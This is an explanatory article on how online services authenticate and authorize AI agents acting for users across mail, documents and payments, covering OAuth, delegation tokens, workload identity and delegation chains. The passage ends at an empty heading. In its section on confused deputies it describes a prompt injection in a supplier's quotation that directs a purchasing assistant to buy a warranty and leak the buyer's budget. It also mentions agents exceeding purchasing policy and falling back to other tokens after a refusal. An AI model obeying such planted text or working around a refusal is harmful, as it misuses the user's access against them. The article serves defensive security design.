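# Cross-platform permission verification for AI agents accessing email, documents and payment systems

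## How services decide what an agent may do

Permission verification for AI agents means checking, at each online service an agent uses, who is making a request and whether they are allowed to do what they ask. An agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools and services. When every action takes place inside one company's systems, one administrator can set the rules and one set of servers can apply them. Office work usually involves several companies' systems. An agent may read mail at one company, open documents at another and pay through a third, and each company checks the agent separately under its own rules.

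An employee might ask an assistant to compare a supplier's quotation with a budget sheet. The quotation, from Acme, is in the employee's Outlook mailbox, and the budget sheet is in Google Drive. If the price fits, the assistant should reorder from Acme's online shop, spending at most $500 an order and $1,000 a month. It should then draft a reply to Acme for the employee to send. Four companies make the five permission decisions this task requires.

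| Decision | Who makes it | What that company can see | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the mail | Microsoft | The employee's account, the assistant's registration, the mailbox | The budget, the spending limits |
| Read the sheet | Google | The employee's account, the assistant's registration, the file | The quotation, the reason for opening the file |
| Create the draft | Microsoft | The text and the addressee | Whether the order went through |
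| Place the order | Acme | The customer account, the goods, the price | The budget sheet, the employee's instruction |
| Charge the card | The bank that issued the card | The card, the merchant, the amount, earlier charges | Usually the goods, and always the budget sheet |

Testing the condition "if the price fits" requires comparing a number held at Microsoft with a number held at Google. Acme acts on the result but has never seen the budget. Only the assistant, which the four companies are supposed to be checking, has all the information.

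### Tokens in place of passwords

Each row of the table involves both authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request, and authorization, which decides whether that party may do what it asks. A staff badge, for example, identifies its holder at the front door but doesn't determine which rooms they may enter. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, points out that when an agent acts for a user, a service has to authenticate the agent software as a client it can trust, authenticate the user, and record which permissions the user intends to give the agent.

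Most large services use OAuth 2.0, a standard from 2012, to decide what an agent may do. Before OAuth, an application that needed someone's mail asked for their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems with this. The application had to store the password, typically in plain text, and gained far more access than it needed, with no time limit. The user could revoke one application's access only by changing the password, which also revoked access for all the others. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a credential, usually short-lived, that carries only some of the user's rights. Its successor, OAuth 2.1, keeps the design but drops features that proved insecure. It was still a working draft in September 2026.

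OAuth has four roles. When the assistant fetches Acme's quotation, the employee is the resource owner, the person who can grant access. The assistant is the client. Microsoft's identity platform is the authorization server, which issues tokens. Microsoft Graph, the programming interface through which software reaches Outlook mail, is the resource server, which checks the token on each request. The request then runs like this:

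1. The assistant sends the employee's browser to Microsoft's sign-in page, together with its own identifier and the scopes it wants. A scope is a label that names a class of permitted operations, such as reading mail.
2. Microsoft signs the employee in and, if necessary, asks for consent.
3. Microsoft sends the browser back to the assistant with a temporary code, and the assistant exchanges the code for an access token. The password never reaches the assistant. OAuth 2.1 also obliges the assistant to reveal, at this point, a random secret whose hash it sent in step 1, so that a thief who intercepts the code alone can do nothing with it.
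4. The assistant asks Graph for the message and attaches the token to the request.
5. Graph checks the token and returns the message, or refuses.

In step 2, neither Microsoft's nor Google's consent prompt mentions Acme or the $500. According to Microsoft, the key details in its prompt are the permissions the application requires and information about its publisher. An employee sees no prompt if they agreed earlier or if an administrator has agreed for the whole organisation. Only an administrator can grant certain high-privilege permissions. Microsoft puts all the permissions in a request into a single prompt, while Google's *How user authorization works* describes a procedure in which the user approves each scope individually.

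### What the token contains

Many resource servers can read a token without calling the authorization server each time. *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Bertocci) defines a common format for this. In that format, the assistant's token would list its issuer (Microsoft's authorization server), subject (the employee), client (the assistant), audience (Microsoft Graph, the one service that should accept it), scope and expiry time. Before serving a request, the resource server must confirm that the issuer is the expected one, the signature matches that issuer's keys, the audience includes the server's own identifier, and the token has not expired. It then compares the scope with the request. Token formats vary in practice, and the client must treat the token as a string it cannot read.

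These fields prevent different mistakes. If the assistant presented its Microsoft token to Google, Google would refuse it because the issuer and audience would be wrong. Scope limits access within a single company, so a token for Google's Calendar interface does not open Contacts. Expiry limits the damage from a leaked token. But an authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens after the old ones expire, so access the employee approved with one click can outlast the task.

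Scope also enforces one of the employee's wishes. Microsoft requires the Mail.ReadWrite permission to create a draft and a different one, Mail.Send, to send a message. Unless someone grants the assistant Mail.Send, Graph will reject any attempt to send the reply.

When an agent acts for an employee, it needs a valid token, and the employee must also have the right to do what the agent is attempting. Microsoft illustrates this with a permission called Files.Read.All. An application that holds it on behalf of a user, Tom, can read only the files that Tom can already open. If an application holds the permission of the same name in its own right, with no user signed in, it can read every file in the organisation. The name of a permission can therefore be a poor guide to an agent's effective authority, which is what the agent can do once all such limits are applied.

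### Where the decision is made and where it takes effect

In older systems, each resource server decided on every call whether the client was allowed to make it. The operator had to copy the rules to all the servers and keep them in sync, or have every server call a central one. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) describes how OAuth avoids this. The authorization server evaluates the policy once, when it creates the token, and the resource server then only has to validate the token. This makes the authorization server the decision point and the resource server the enforcement point.

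Hardt and colleagues also require resource servers to apply their own rules. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) describes a rough division of work in which the authorization server determines who the client is and what rights it received, while the resource server determines whether the token is valid at this address and whether local policy allows this particular call. Microsoft therefore decides on access to the quotation twice, once when it issues the token and again when it checks what the employee's account may open.

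The separation is efficient, but it limits what each server can do. An authorization server can use only the information available when it issues the token, and the model may not have opened the quotation yet. A resource server can enforce only what the token expresses and what its own rules cover. OAuth defines no scopes, so each authorization server defines its own or adopts them from an extension. A scope is also all or nothing. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* that the standard mechanism cannot express limits such as a cap on volume or a time of day. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, allows structured permissions with parameters, but only where the service supports it. A limit of "at most $500 an order" therefore binds Acme's shop only if Acme's system can represent it.

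South recommends that resource servers leave such decisions to a dedicated authorization server or to an identity provider, the system that signs an organisation's users in and confirms their identity to other services. South also observes that this works best inside one trust domain, such as a company. The employer in the example may well govern both the Outlook mailbox and the Google account this way, but it does not govern Acme's shop. Chen and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a manufacturer's procurement agent calls the ordering system of a supplier that has never dealt with the manufacturer. The supplier would have to determine that an identifiable organisation runs the agent, that the agent has authority for this operation, that it acts for the employee it names, and that nobody has since withdrawn any of this. An ordinary shop login does not fully establish any of these.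 The card charge is normally not part of the OAuth exchange. The shop asks the bank for approval through a card network, and the bank never sees the assistant's tokens for mail and documents.

### What an agent changes

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol in which an MCP server offers tools and data to an MCP client. Whatever the protocol, a service treats an agent like any other client with a token. Agents differ from other clients in what happens before the request reaches the service.

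In an ordinary shopping application, a click on "Place order" is good evidence that somebody wanted the order. South makes the broader point that buttons, forms and menus leave a clear record of intent. When an employee instructs an assistant, by contrast, the employee states a goal and the model picks the steps at run time, so nobody has consented to the full list of steps beforehand. The model might search old mail for last year's price, open a second spreadsheet because the first one refers to it, or split the purchase into two orders.

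The timing of a consent request can make it harder for the user to judge. Chen and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks an assistant on Monday to plan a picnic. On Tuesday afternoon she sees a consent screen for booking parks and writing to her calendar. The screen does not mention the picnic, and Alice can only grant or deny the request, although she would like to know which park it is for and what it costs. If she instead grants everything on Monday, the assistant acts on that permission in ways she did not foresee, "possibly hundreds of calls later", as Dissanayaka puts it. Chen and colleagues therefore separate authority at the grant layer (the agent may book parks) from evidence at the execution layer (Alice approved this park, on this date, for $25). OAuth supplies the authority but has no standard for the evidence.

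The usual precaution against a program that may do unexpected things is least privilege, the principle that it should hold only the rights its task needs. In one of Microsoft's examples, an application that displays a user's profile needs permission to read the profile, and would be over-privileged if it could also change it. The assistant cannot follow this principle fully because the available scopes do not match its task. For the budget sheet, Google offers one scope that lets an application read all of the employee's spreadsheets without changing them, and another that covers only the files the employee uses with that application but lets it edit and delete them. No Google Sheets scope limits an application to reading one file, and none can restrict it to a single tab. Either choice therefore leaves some excess permission, the part of a grant that goes beyond what the employee meant to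 allow. Google recommends the per-file scope, which seems right for a budget sheet because a colleague may notice and repair a damaged cell, but nobody can undo a leak of the employee's other spreadsheets. Excess permission also arises in the mailbox, where Mail.ReadWrite, which the draft requires, lets the assistant change and delete the employee's other messages.

Excess permission matters more when outsiders can steer the program that holds it. A program that someone tricks into misusing its rights is called a confused deputy. For example, a file-conversion service might be able to open every folder on a company's server. A clerk with access to only one folder asks it to convert the payroll file. The service opens the file with its own rights, so every check on the file server passes, and the clerk can read everyone's salary without anyone stealing a password.

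A language model is unusually easy to turn into a confused deputy because its instructions and the material it reads both arrive as text. Prompt injection is text in a message, document or page that a model treats as an instruction, even though the text's author has no right to instruct the model. Suppose Acme's quotation includes a line in small print telling purchasing assistants to add the extended warranty and mention the customer's remaining budget in their reply. The assistant has a valid token for the budget sheet, which Acme's salesperson cannot open, so if it obeys the line it becomes Acme's confused deputy. The reply would wait in the drafts folder, where the employee might notice the budget figure, but nothing would stop the warranty purchase if the order stayed under $500.

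The outcome can also go wrong without an attacker. Three $400 orders in one month would each stay within the limit per order but together exceed the monthly limit. Chen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a trip has a spending limit of 100 units and one agent books the flight while another books the hotel. Each authorization can be valid even though the two together overspend, and separately administered services have no standard way to enforce a shared total. Even if Microsoft, Google, Acme and the bank each apply their own rules correctly, the employee, the employer and the four companies still need a way to know whether the five decisions together match what the employee meant.

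## What an agent's identity proves

A natural first step is to give the assistant its own identity, so that each of the four companies at least knows which agent is calling. An agent identity consists of an identifier that belongs to one agent and a credential that lets the agent prove the identifier is its own. The identifier alone proves nothing, because anyone can copy it into a request.

An agent could use one of several kinds of account that organisations already have. A user account represents a person, so if an assistant signs in to Outlook with an employee's password, the records will attribute the assistant's actions to the employee. A service account represents a program, but administrators often let several programs share one. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team, short of time, that runs a procurement agent on an existing service account with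 broad purchasing rights. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders that broke company policy and changed suppliers' bank details. The investigators have chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs, but none of these clearly shows what happened.

An application registration is an authorization server's record of a piece of software. All copies of that software can share one registration, even when different customers run them. A model's name is even less informative, because the same model can run inside thousands of unrelated agents. The name also comes with no key that a service could check.

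*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that organisations should give agents their own identities for accountability, with identifiers, credentials and rights bound to the user or system that operates them. The post criticises people who share their passwords with agents, which makes it harder to tell who did what. It also criticises developers who give agents long-lived API keys, secret strings that a program sends with each call, because anyone who obtains such a key can use it. Vendors have begun to sell alternatives, including Microsoft Entra Agent ID.

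### From a name to a proof

Engineers had the same problem earlier with ordinary server software. A large company runs thousands of programs that start and stop all day, and storing a password for each one would give thieves many passwords to steal. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely deployed set of specifications, gives each running program, or workload, an identifier consisting of a trust domain and a path. The assistant's identifier might be the employer's domain name followed by "purchasing-assistant".

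Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, apply this method to agents. Their text is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, and its July 2026 version treats an agent as one more kind of workload. The assistant would obtain proof of its name roughly like this:

1. An administrator at the employer decides which properties a program must have to receive the name.
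2. When the assistant starts, a provisioning component collects evidence about it, such as where it is running, which platform launched it and whether its software matches a known version.
3. If the evidence satisfies the employer's policy, the component issues a short-lived credential that ties a cryptographic key to the name.
4. The assistant presents the credential to a service and uses the private half of the key to prove that it is the rightful holder.
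5. Before the credential expires, the component repeats the check and issues another.

Nobody has to store a password for the assistant, and a stolen credential soon stops working. One of SPIFFE's three credential formats, the JWT-SVID, doesn't require its holder to prove possession of a private key, so anyone with a copy can use it until it expires.

An agent can prove its identity most simply when it connects directly to the service. The two exchange certificates as they open the encrypted connection. But many companies place a gateway between them, which can pass on the agent's calls or refuse them. The agent's connection ends at the gateway, which opens a second connection to the service, so the service receives only the gateway's certificate.

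The IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group deals with this by putting the proof in the message itself. A SPIFFE identifier also counts as a WIMSE identifier. The assistant carries a Workload Identity Token, which links its identifier to a public key. For each request, it also signs a proof token with the matching private key. The proof token contains the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique number and a hash of the identity token. Someone who copies the identity token from a log file can't produce the required proof token.

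Another way to do this is with HTTP message signatures. The assistant signs parts of the web request itself, including a digest of the content, so a gateway that alters the order invalidates the signature. Visa builds on this technique for the signed requests that shopping agents send to merchants. The signature protects only the parts the agent signs. Kasselman and colleagues point out that the request target component usually contains the path and query but not the host name. If the assistant signed an order's path and content but left out the host, someone who intercepted the order could forward it to a different shop that uses the same path, and the signature would still verify.

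SPIFFE and WIMSE are designed for services that already have a reason to trust the credential's issuer. Client ID Metadata Documents are designed for cases where an authorization server has no record of the client. Normally, a developer registers an application with each authorization server in advance and receives a client ID from each. Under this newer scheme, the client ID is the web address of a document, which the authorization server fetches to get the application's name, the addresses where it may return the user after sign-in, and other details.

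Identifying an agent by a description published at a web address saves a great deal of paperwork, but it proves only that whoever controls the address published the description. A fraudster can buy a plausible domain name and publish a flawless description there.

### What the service has learned

When Google receives a request from the assistant with a valid signature, it knows that the sender holds a key that a particular issuer tied to a particular name. If Google trusts the issuer, it also knows that the software passed the issuer's checks when it received its latest credential. Both facts are about the software and its operator.

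The proof of identity does not cover the language model. Kasselman and colleagues depict the agent as a program that calls a model, and they forbid giving the model access to the agent's credentials, so that prompt injection cannot make it reveal them. That seems clearly right, but it does not protect against the small print in Acme's quotation. If the small print leads the model to request the extended warranty, the program will sign that order as it signs any other.

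A valid signature also doesn't show that the agent is the same one somebody tested. Suppose the employer approves the assistant in March, after testing it with one model and two tools. In June its developer switches to another model, rewrites the prompt and adds a third tool. The assistant's identifier can stay the same through all these changes. Kasselman and colleagues want it to remain stable for the lifetime of the workload identity, because access decisions and audit records refer to it.

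An operator can make the check stricter by including the agent's configuration in the evidence in step 2. An unapproved change could then stop the agent from getting its next credential. But Kasselman and colleagues do not require any particular check, and a model that runs on someone else's servers can change without any change to the agent's own software. Google would have to ask the employer what the check covers.

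A new identifier after every change would solve this, but administrators would have to grant every permission again and investigators would have to piece together one agent's history from dozens of names. It is probably better to keep the identifier stable and record the model and tool versions in the credential as additional attributes, which Kasselman and colleagues allow. Services would first have to agree on what those attributes mean. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public which metadata an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether the identity should be tied to hardware, software or an organisation.

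### The Agent Identity Management System

Proof of identity is only part of what an organisation needs to run agents. Kasselman and colleagues call the full set of functions an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. AIMS is a conceptual model, and an organisation could spread its functions over many products. Six of the functions form a stack, in which each layer relies on the ones beneath it.

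| Layer, from the bottom up | What it means for the assistant |
|---|---|
| Identifier | One name, which stays the same while the identity lasts |
| Credentials | A key tied to that name, with an expiry time |
| Provisioning | The check on the software before each new credential |
| Authentication | Proof to a service that the assistant holds the key |
| Authorization | An OAuth token for reading the quotation |
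| Monitoring and remediation | Records of each action, and narrower access after a warning |

The order matters because a fault in one layer undermines the layers above it. For instance, if two agents share a credential, even carefully kept monitoring records will attribute one agent's orders to the other. Policy and compliance run alongside the whole stack. Policy consists of the settings for all the layers, and compliance means comparing what the agents did with what the policy allows.

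AIMS shows which existing standard can do which job and introduces no new protocol. This may help engineers who would otherwise invent their own scheme. Kasselman and colleagues call the task an agent receives its "mission", and they expect a planning step to turn the mission into specific access requests before the agent asks for any, but how that step works is outside the scope of their draft. Someone still has to determine that an employee's instruction to "reorder if the price fits" calls for read access to one spreadsheet and permission to spend up to $500. If the agent's own model does the planning, the agent is drawing up the request for the permissions that are meant to control it.

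NIST is working on the same subject but has not issued formal guidance. In its August post, it promised a sequel on principles for durable agent design, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) continued the series on 27 October 2026. Both posts feed into a project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds example systems with industry. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whose title uses "SI" for "super intelligence", the centre has published a summary of the comments on the February concept paper and now takes feedback on a rolling basis. It has not yet released a draft project description or decided whether to build a demonstration.

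Even a finished project might not help Acme. *Shaping the future of AI security*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of the concept paper, says the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, although later phases may. An agent that a customer's company sends to a shop is external in this sense.

### Does knowing the agent settle its access?

Much of the interest in agent identity rests on the claim that a service can decide an agent's access if it knows which agent is calling. Four things have to be true for this claim to hold.

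1. The caller really is the agent that the identifier names.
2. The agent is still, in the respects that matter, the one for which somebody set the permissions.
3. The service has rules for that identifier.
4. The right decision depends on the agent alone.

The standards above provide good evidence that the caller is the agent it appears to be, provided the agent uses them and keeps its private key safe. An administrator can require this inside a company, but Acme cannot. NIST observes that businesses dealing with consumers' agents have little or no control over those agents' identities and may struggle to tell an agent from a human, especially when the user has shared a password. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for sign-in standards, is looking at authenticators for agents that would be bound to their users, but NIST says the work is in its early phases.

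An identity check gives little evidence about whether the agent is still the one that somebody approved, as the change of model in June illustrates. A service could reasonably rely on the operator's reputation instead. It would then be trusting the employer or the developer to manage changes well, and could use the identifier only to determine whom to blame if they didn't.

Rules have to match the identifier, which causes problems when two vendors are involved. Microsoft and Google each issued the assistant a client ID when its developer registered it, and the two IDs are unrelated. If Google's security staff wanted to warn Microsoft that the assistant was misbehaving, they could not work out its Microsoft ID from their own tokens. The developer knows both IDs, and the employer could keep a list of them. SPIFFE does not solve this, because its identifiers are unique only within a trust domain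 and Google would need a reason to accept the employer's domain.

A Client ID Metadata Document would do better. If both companies accepted it, the developer could use the same web address at each, and the companies would agree on which software was calling. Each company would still have its own rules for that software, and the address would not distinguish the employer's assistant from the copies that the developer's other customers run.

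The agent's identity alone can't determine whether to allow a request. If the employer runs the assistant for a thousand employees under a single identifier, every request for mail comes from the same agent, but Microsoft should open Acme's quotation only when the assistant is acting for the employee who received it. If Microsoft checked only the agent's identity, it would have to give the agent access to all thousand mailboxes or none. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require the resource server to consider both the client and the subject named in the access token.

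The employer could instead run a thousand copies and give each its own identifier. Kasselman and colleagues require exactly one identifier per agent, but it's unclear under that rule whether a thousand copies are one agent or a thousand. With separate identifiers, an administrator can block one copy that has been misled by the small print in a quotation and leave the rest running. But the identifier of copy 412 doesn't show whose assistant it is. Someone has to record that it works for this employee, and Microsoft has to trust the record. Either way, the service also needs to know who the user is and whether that user gave the agent the right to act.

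## Acting for a user and acting in its own right

The assistant can request the budget sheet from Google in three ways. Under impersonation, it uses the employee's own credentials, for instance by working in a browser where the employee has already signed in, and Google can identify only the employee. Under delegation, it acts for the employee under its own name, and Google can identify both. The assistant can also act on its own authority, with rights that an administrator gave it directly and no user involved.

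The difference is visible in the access token. If Google issued its tokens in the standard JWT format, a token for reading the sheet under delegation might decode to this:

```
{
  "iss": "google-authorization-server",
  "sub": "employee-1207",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant" },
  "client_id": "office-chat",
  "aud": "google-sheets",
  "scope": "spreadsheets.readonly",
  "exp": 1796310000
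}
```

Real tokens use web addresses and long identifiers instead of these readable names. The subject (sub) is the person whose rights are in use, and the actor (act) is the agent using them. The expiry time (exp) counts seconds since the start of 1970 and here means 3 p.m. UTC on 3 December 2026. The client ID identifies the application the employee uses to reach the assistant. It would be enough to identify the agent if the application contained only one, but a chat application may host a purchasing agent, a travel agent and a dozen others under one client ID, and then only the actor field distinguishes them.

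| Field | Impersonation | Delegation | Own authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The employee | The employee | The assistant |
| Actor | Absent | The assistant | Absent |
| Audience | Google Sheets | Google Sheets | Google Sheets |
| Scope | Often everything the employee's session allows | What the employee granted | What an administrator granted |
| Expiry | The end of the employee's session | Usually about an hour | Usually about an hour, but the assistant can get a new token with no user present |

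South wants delegation to replace impersonation. When an agent impersonates a user, its actions are recorded under the user's name, as they would be if the user had shared a password. Google also couldn't apply a rule such as "agents may not edit files marked final", because the agent's request would look like a person's.

An agent's own authority suits work that belongs to no particular user, such as a nightly check of stock levels. South observes that one agent may alternate between working independently and working for a user, and Microsoft Entra Agent ID has separate token flows for the two. If the assistant holds both kinds of token for Google Sheets and Google refuses the delegated one, the model may try the agent's own token, so the program around the model should probably choose the token when the task begins and keep the model from switching.

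### Tying consent to a named agent

OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693), a 2020 standard, is the usual way to produce a token that names both the employee and the assistant. The assistant sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the employee, and an actor token, which represents the assistant. It can also state the audience and scope it wants. The server checks both tokens, applies its own policy and returns a new token with the employee as subject and the assistant as actor. If the assistant sends no actor token, the result is normally an impersonation token. A subject token can also carry a "may_act" field, which lists who is allowed to become the actor.

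RFC 8693 lets the server decide whether to accept the exchange. The employee may have agreed months ago that the chat application could read spreadsheets, and the server may treat that as sufficient reason to issue a token to any agent inside the application, including one the employee never agreed to.

A 2025 proposal to the IETF, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, addresses this with two parameters, requested_actor and actor_token. They fit into the ordinary sign-in procedure:

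1. The assistant authenticates and obtains an actor token of its own.
2. The chat application sends the employee's browser to the authorization server. The request includes the assistant's identifier as requested_actor.
3. The server asks the employee to let this assistant, using this application, have these scopes.
4. If the employee agrees, the server issues a temporary code tied to the employee, the application and the assistant.
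5. The application sends back the code together with the actor token. The server checks that the actor token belongs to the agent the employee approved, and only then issues an access token with that agent in the actor field.

If the travel agent in the same application tried to use the code, the exchange would fail at the last step. This is an improvement and needs no new kind of token, but the employee would still be agreeing to a scope rather than a task. The authorization server also has to recognise the assistant's identifier, which is easy inside one company and much harder when the employer issued the identifier and Google runs the server.

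### What the agent can in fact do

A valid delegation token does not by itself give the assistant access to anything. Its effective authority is whatever survives four separate limits:

effective authority = U ∩ G ∩ P ∩ R

U is the set of operations the user may perform, G is the set granted to the agent, P is the set the organisation's policy allows, and R is the set the resource's own rules allow. An operation must be in all four sets, written U ∩ G ∩ P ∩ R. In Microsoft's example, Tom's application can read only the files Tom can already open, which is the intersection of U and G.

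Suppose the employee has given the assistant Google's read-only scope for spreadsheets, but the employer forbids agents from opening payroll files. Google also limits how many requests per minute an application can make for each user.

| Operation | User (U) | Grant (G) | Policy (P) | Resource (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the budget sheet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Edit the budget sheet | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
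| Read the payroll sheet | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Read a manager's private sheet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Read the budget sheet a thousand times in a minute | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read an old sheet of supplier complaints | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The last row shows excess permission. The assistant can read the complaints even though the employee never meant it to, because the employee's intent is not one of the four sets. The rule limits the damage a misled assistant can do, but it may still allow much more access than the task needs. It also works only if somebody applies every term. The employer's rule about payroll files, for example, doesn't restrict access through Google unless an administrator has entered it in Google's settings or placed a gateway in front of Google that enforces it.

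When the assistant acts in its own right, U no longer applies, leaving G ∩ P ∩ R. Google doesn't check what the employee may open, because the request involves no employee. If an administrator has given the assistant access to every spreadsheet in the organisation, it can read the manager's private sheet.

An assistant acting in its own right doesn't always have broader access, though. If a colleague shares only the budget sheet with the assistant's own account, the assistant can access just that file, which is narrower than any read-only scope Google offers for delegation. But the assistant could become a confused deputy, using its access on behalf of colleagues who cannot open the sheet themselves. To prevent this, the assistant's operator has to control who may instruct it.

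Impersonation removes the grant term instead. The assistant can do whatever the employee's session allows, and the parts of P and R that concern agents have no effect because nobody can tell that an agent is acting.

The rule assumes one user per request. South points out that agents also work for groups, for example in a shared chat channel, and that no popular protocol supports this. If five members of the purchasing team share the assistant and only three may open the budget sheet, it isn't obvious what U should be. Using the rights of whoever asked is the natural choice, but it could reveal the budget to the other two members, because all five can read the channel. Using only the rights all five share is safe, but the assistant then couldn't open the budget sheet.

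### When one agent hands work to another

The assistant might pass the price comparison to a specialised spreadsheet agent. RFC 8693 records such a chain by nesting one actor inside another:

```
"sub": "employee-1207",
"act": {
  "sub": "spreadsheet-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "purchasing-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor makes the request, and the inner one handed it the work. Under the standard, services should treat earlier actors as information only and base access decisions on the subject, the current actor and the token's other main fields. The names of earlier actors therefore help an investigator afterwards but don't block a request. Nesting also doesn't give the spreadsheet agent fewer rights than the assistant, so the authorization server has to reduce them when it issues the new token.

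In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) insist that each step in a chain must narrow the set of permitted actions. Otherwise, an agent at the end of the chain could gain rights that the employee never gave the first agent. One way to prevent this is to use a token that its holder can restrict but not expand.

Researchers, most of them at Google, described such a token, the macaroon, in 2014. It relies on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. If Google Sheets accepted macaroons, it would keep a secret key k and give the assistant an identifier together with the code s₀:

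s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)
s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "only the budget sheet")
s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only until 3 p.m.")

The assistant computes s₁ and s₂ without contacting Google. It then gives the spreadsheet agent the identifier, the two restrictions and s₂, but not s₀ or s₁. The spreadsheet agent can add a third restriction in the same way, but it cannot remove the time limit because it would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. When the request arrives, Google recomputes the chain from k using the restrictions listed in the macaroon. It accepts the request only if it meets every restriction and the final codes match.

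Only a party that knows k can check a macaroon, which is awkward when the parties are different companies. Later designs replace the shared secret with public-key signatures. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), proposed in 2026, uses an ordinary signed JWT for a single delegation and a chain of signed blocks for several. Each block can add restrictions, and a service can verify the whole chain with the issuer's public key. A shop like Acme could then check a chain that began at the employer without the two sharing a secret, but Acme would still have to understand the restrictions and decide whether to trust the employer's key.

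These tokens make narrowing possible, but the assistant can still hand over its token unrestricted, and a model manipulated by a prompt injection might do so. Narrowing also applies to each token separately, so it does not enforce a shared total. Two purchasing agents that each hold a copy of a token limited to $1,000 a month could still spend $2,000 between them.

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, keep the delegation out of the token because, they argue, a token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, while the circumstances that justified it may change. In their framework, a delegation is a contract with conditions that the system evaluates on every request. One of their examples is an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company network. With an ordinary token, a server might check the network at two o'clock, and the agent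 could keep reading until three even if it had left the network. Their framework would reject the agent's first request from outside the network.

The framework builds on relation-based access control, in which permissions follow from relationships. For example, a user may open a file because she belongs to a team that owns the folder containing it. Google's Zanzibar system works this way at large scale, and Ibrahim and Li use an open-source counterpart, OpenFGA. They add agents, delegations and scopes to a company's existing graph of relationships. The company's original rules don't change, and an agent's request must satisfy both those rules and the new ones. This is close to the intersection described above. Scopes can refer to resources, as in "edit proposals but not budgets", because nobody can list in advance every action an agent might attempt.

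Ibrahim and Li proved that the overlay preserves the existing policy and that its decisions about agents are sound. They also measured how much time it adds to access checks on large synthetic models. The proofs are valuable because an administrator could add agents without worrying that employees' own access would change. Because the models are synthetic, the benchmarks can't show whether administrators would write sensible conditions. The design also needs a graph that covers all the resources. An employer could maintain one for its own systems, but Microsoft and Google would each have to consult it before serving a request, and Acme has no reason to.

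### Is OAuth enough?

Engineers disagree about whether agents need a new identity system or only more careful use of the existing one. South favors the existing system, arguing that an agent that calls an outside service is a client application, so two decades of practice with clients apply to it. In their IETF draft, Kasselman and colleagues also build their whole model from existing standards. Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that the identity systems built for people have "collapsed" under agents, and that infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles.

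The two camps disagree less than this suggests. South says that OAuth 2.1 works well within a single trust domain while the user is present, but may fall short when agents cross domains, work unattended for a long time or serve several users at once. Otsuka and colleagues accept that OAuth handles a single delegation well, and they rate SPIFFE and WIMSE, the workload standards that Kasselman and colleagues rely on, as ready for production. The camps disagree mostly about whether the gaps call for extensions or a replacement, and the case for a replacement rests on several premises, some weaker than others.

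OAuth has had a procedure for programs with no user present since 2012, and its token exchange needs no browser either. The argument that OAuth cannot govern agents that start other agents because it was designed for people at browsers is therefore only partly right about the history. That premise fits SAML much better, since this older sign-in standard, which Otsuka and colleagues also reject, does depend on browser sessions.

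Their premise about chains is stronger. OAuth can record a chain in nested actor fields, but each new token carries only the signature of the server that issued it, so a service at the end of the chain must trust that server's record of every earlier step. Otsuka and colleagues call the lack of a deployed standard for verifying such chains the central gap in accountability, and South also lists chains of agents among the unsolved problems. Signed chains such as AIP's suggest that an extension to OAuth could close much of the gap if companies adopt the same one.

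Otsuka and colleagues also argue that proof of an agent's identity doesn't guarantee its behaviour, because the same language model can produce different outputs from the same input. This is true, but it doesn't show that the identity system is at fault. A passport doesn't predict its holder's behaviour either, and a new kind of credential would not make the model more predictable. Unpredictable behaviour is a good reason for tight limits and monitoring, since a shop that refuses orders above $500 will refuse them however erratic the model is.

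Evidence from current practice is also ambiguous. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent principals, and 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If most organisations aren't using the existing standards for agents, their problems are weak evidence of how well the standards would work. But low adoption could equally mean that the standards are too cumbersome, which would favour a new design.

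Both sides agree that asking a person to approve everything does not scale. South expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. Otsuka and colleagues make the same complaint about CIBA, a standard that can send an approval request to the user's phone. Any replacement protocol would have the same problem, because it could not make people read faster.

The conservative side has the better case for most of the employee's task. Reading the quotation, reading the sheet and creating the draft each involve one user, one agent and one service that the employer already deals with, and OAuth covers that. Otsuka and colleagues have a point about the order at Acme, especially if the assistant hands it to another agent. Even there, the problems they identify in their survey of the standards are mostly missing pieces, which companies can add while keeping what works.

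### Consent from the user but not from the platform

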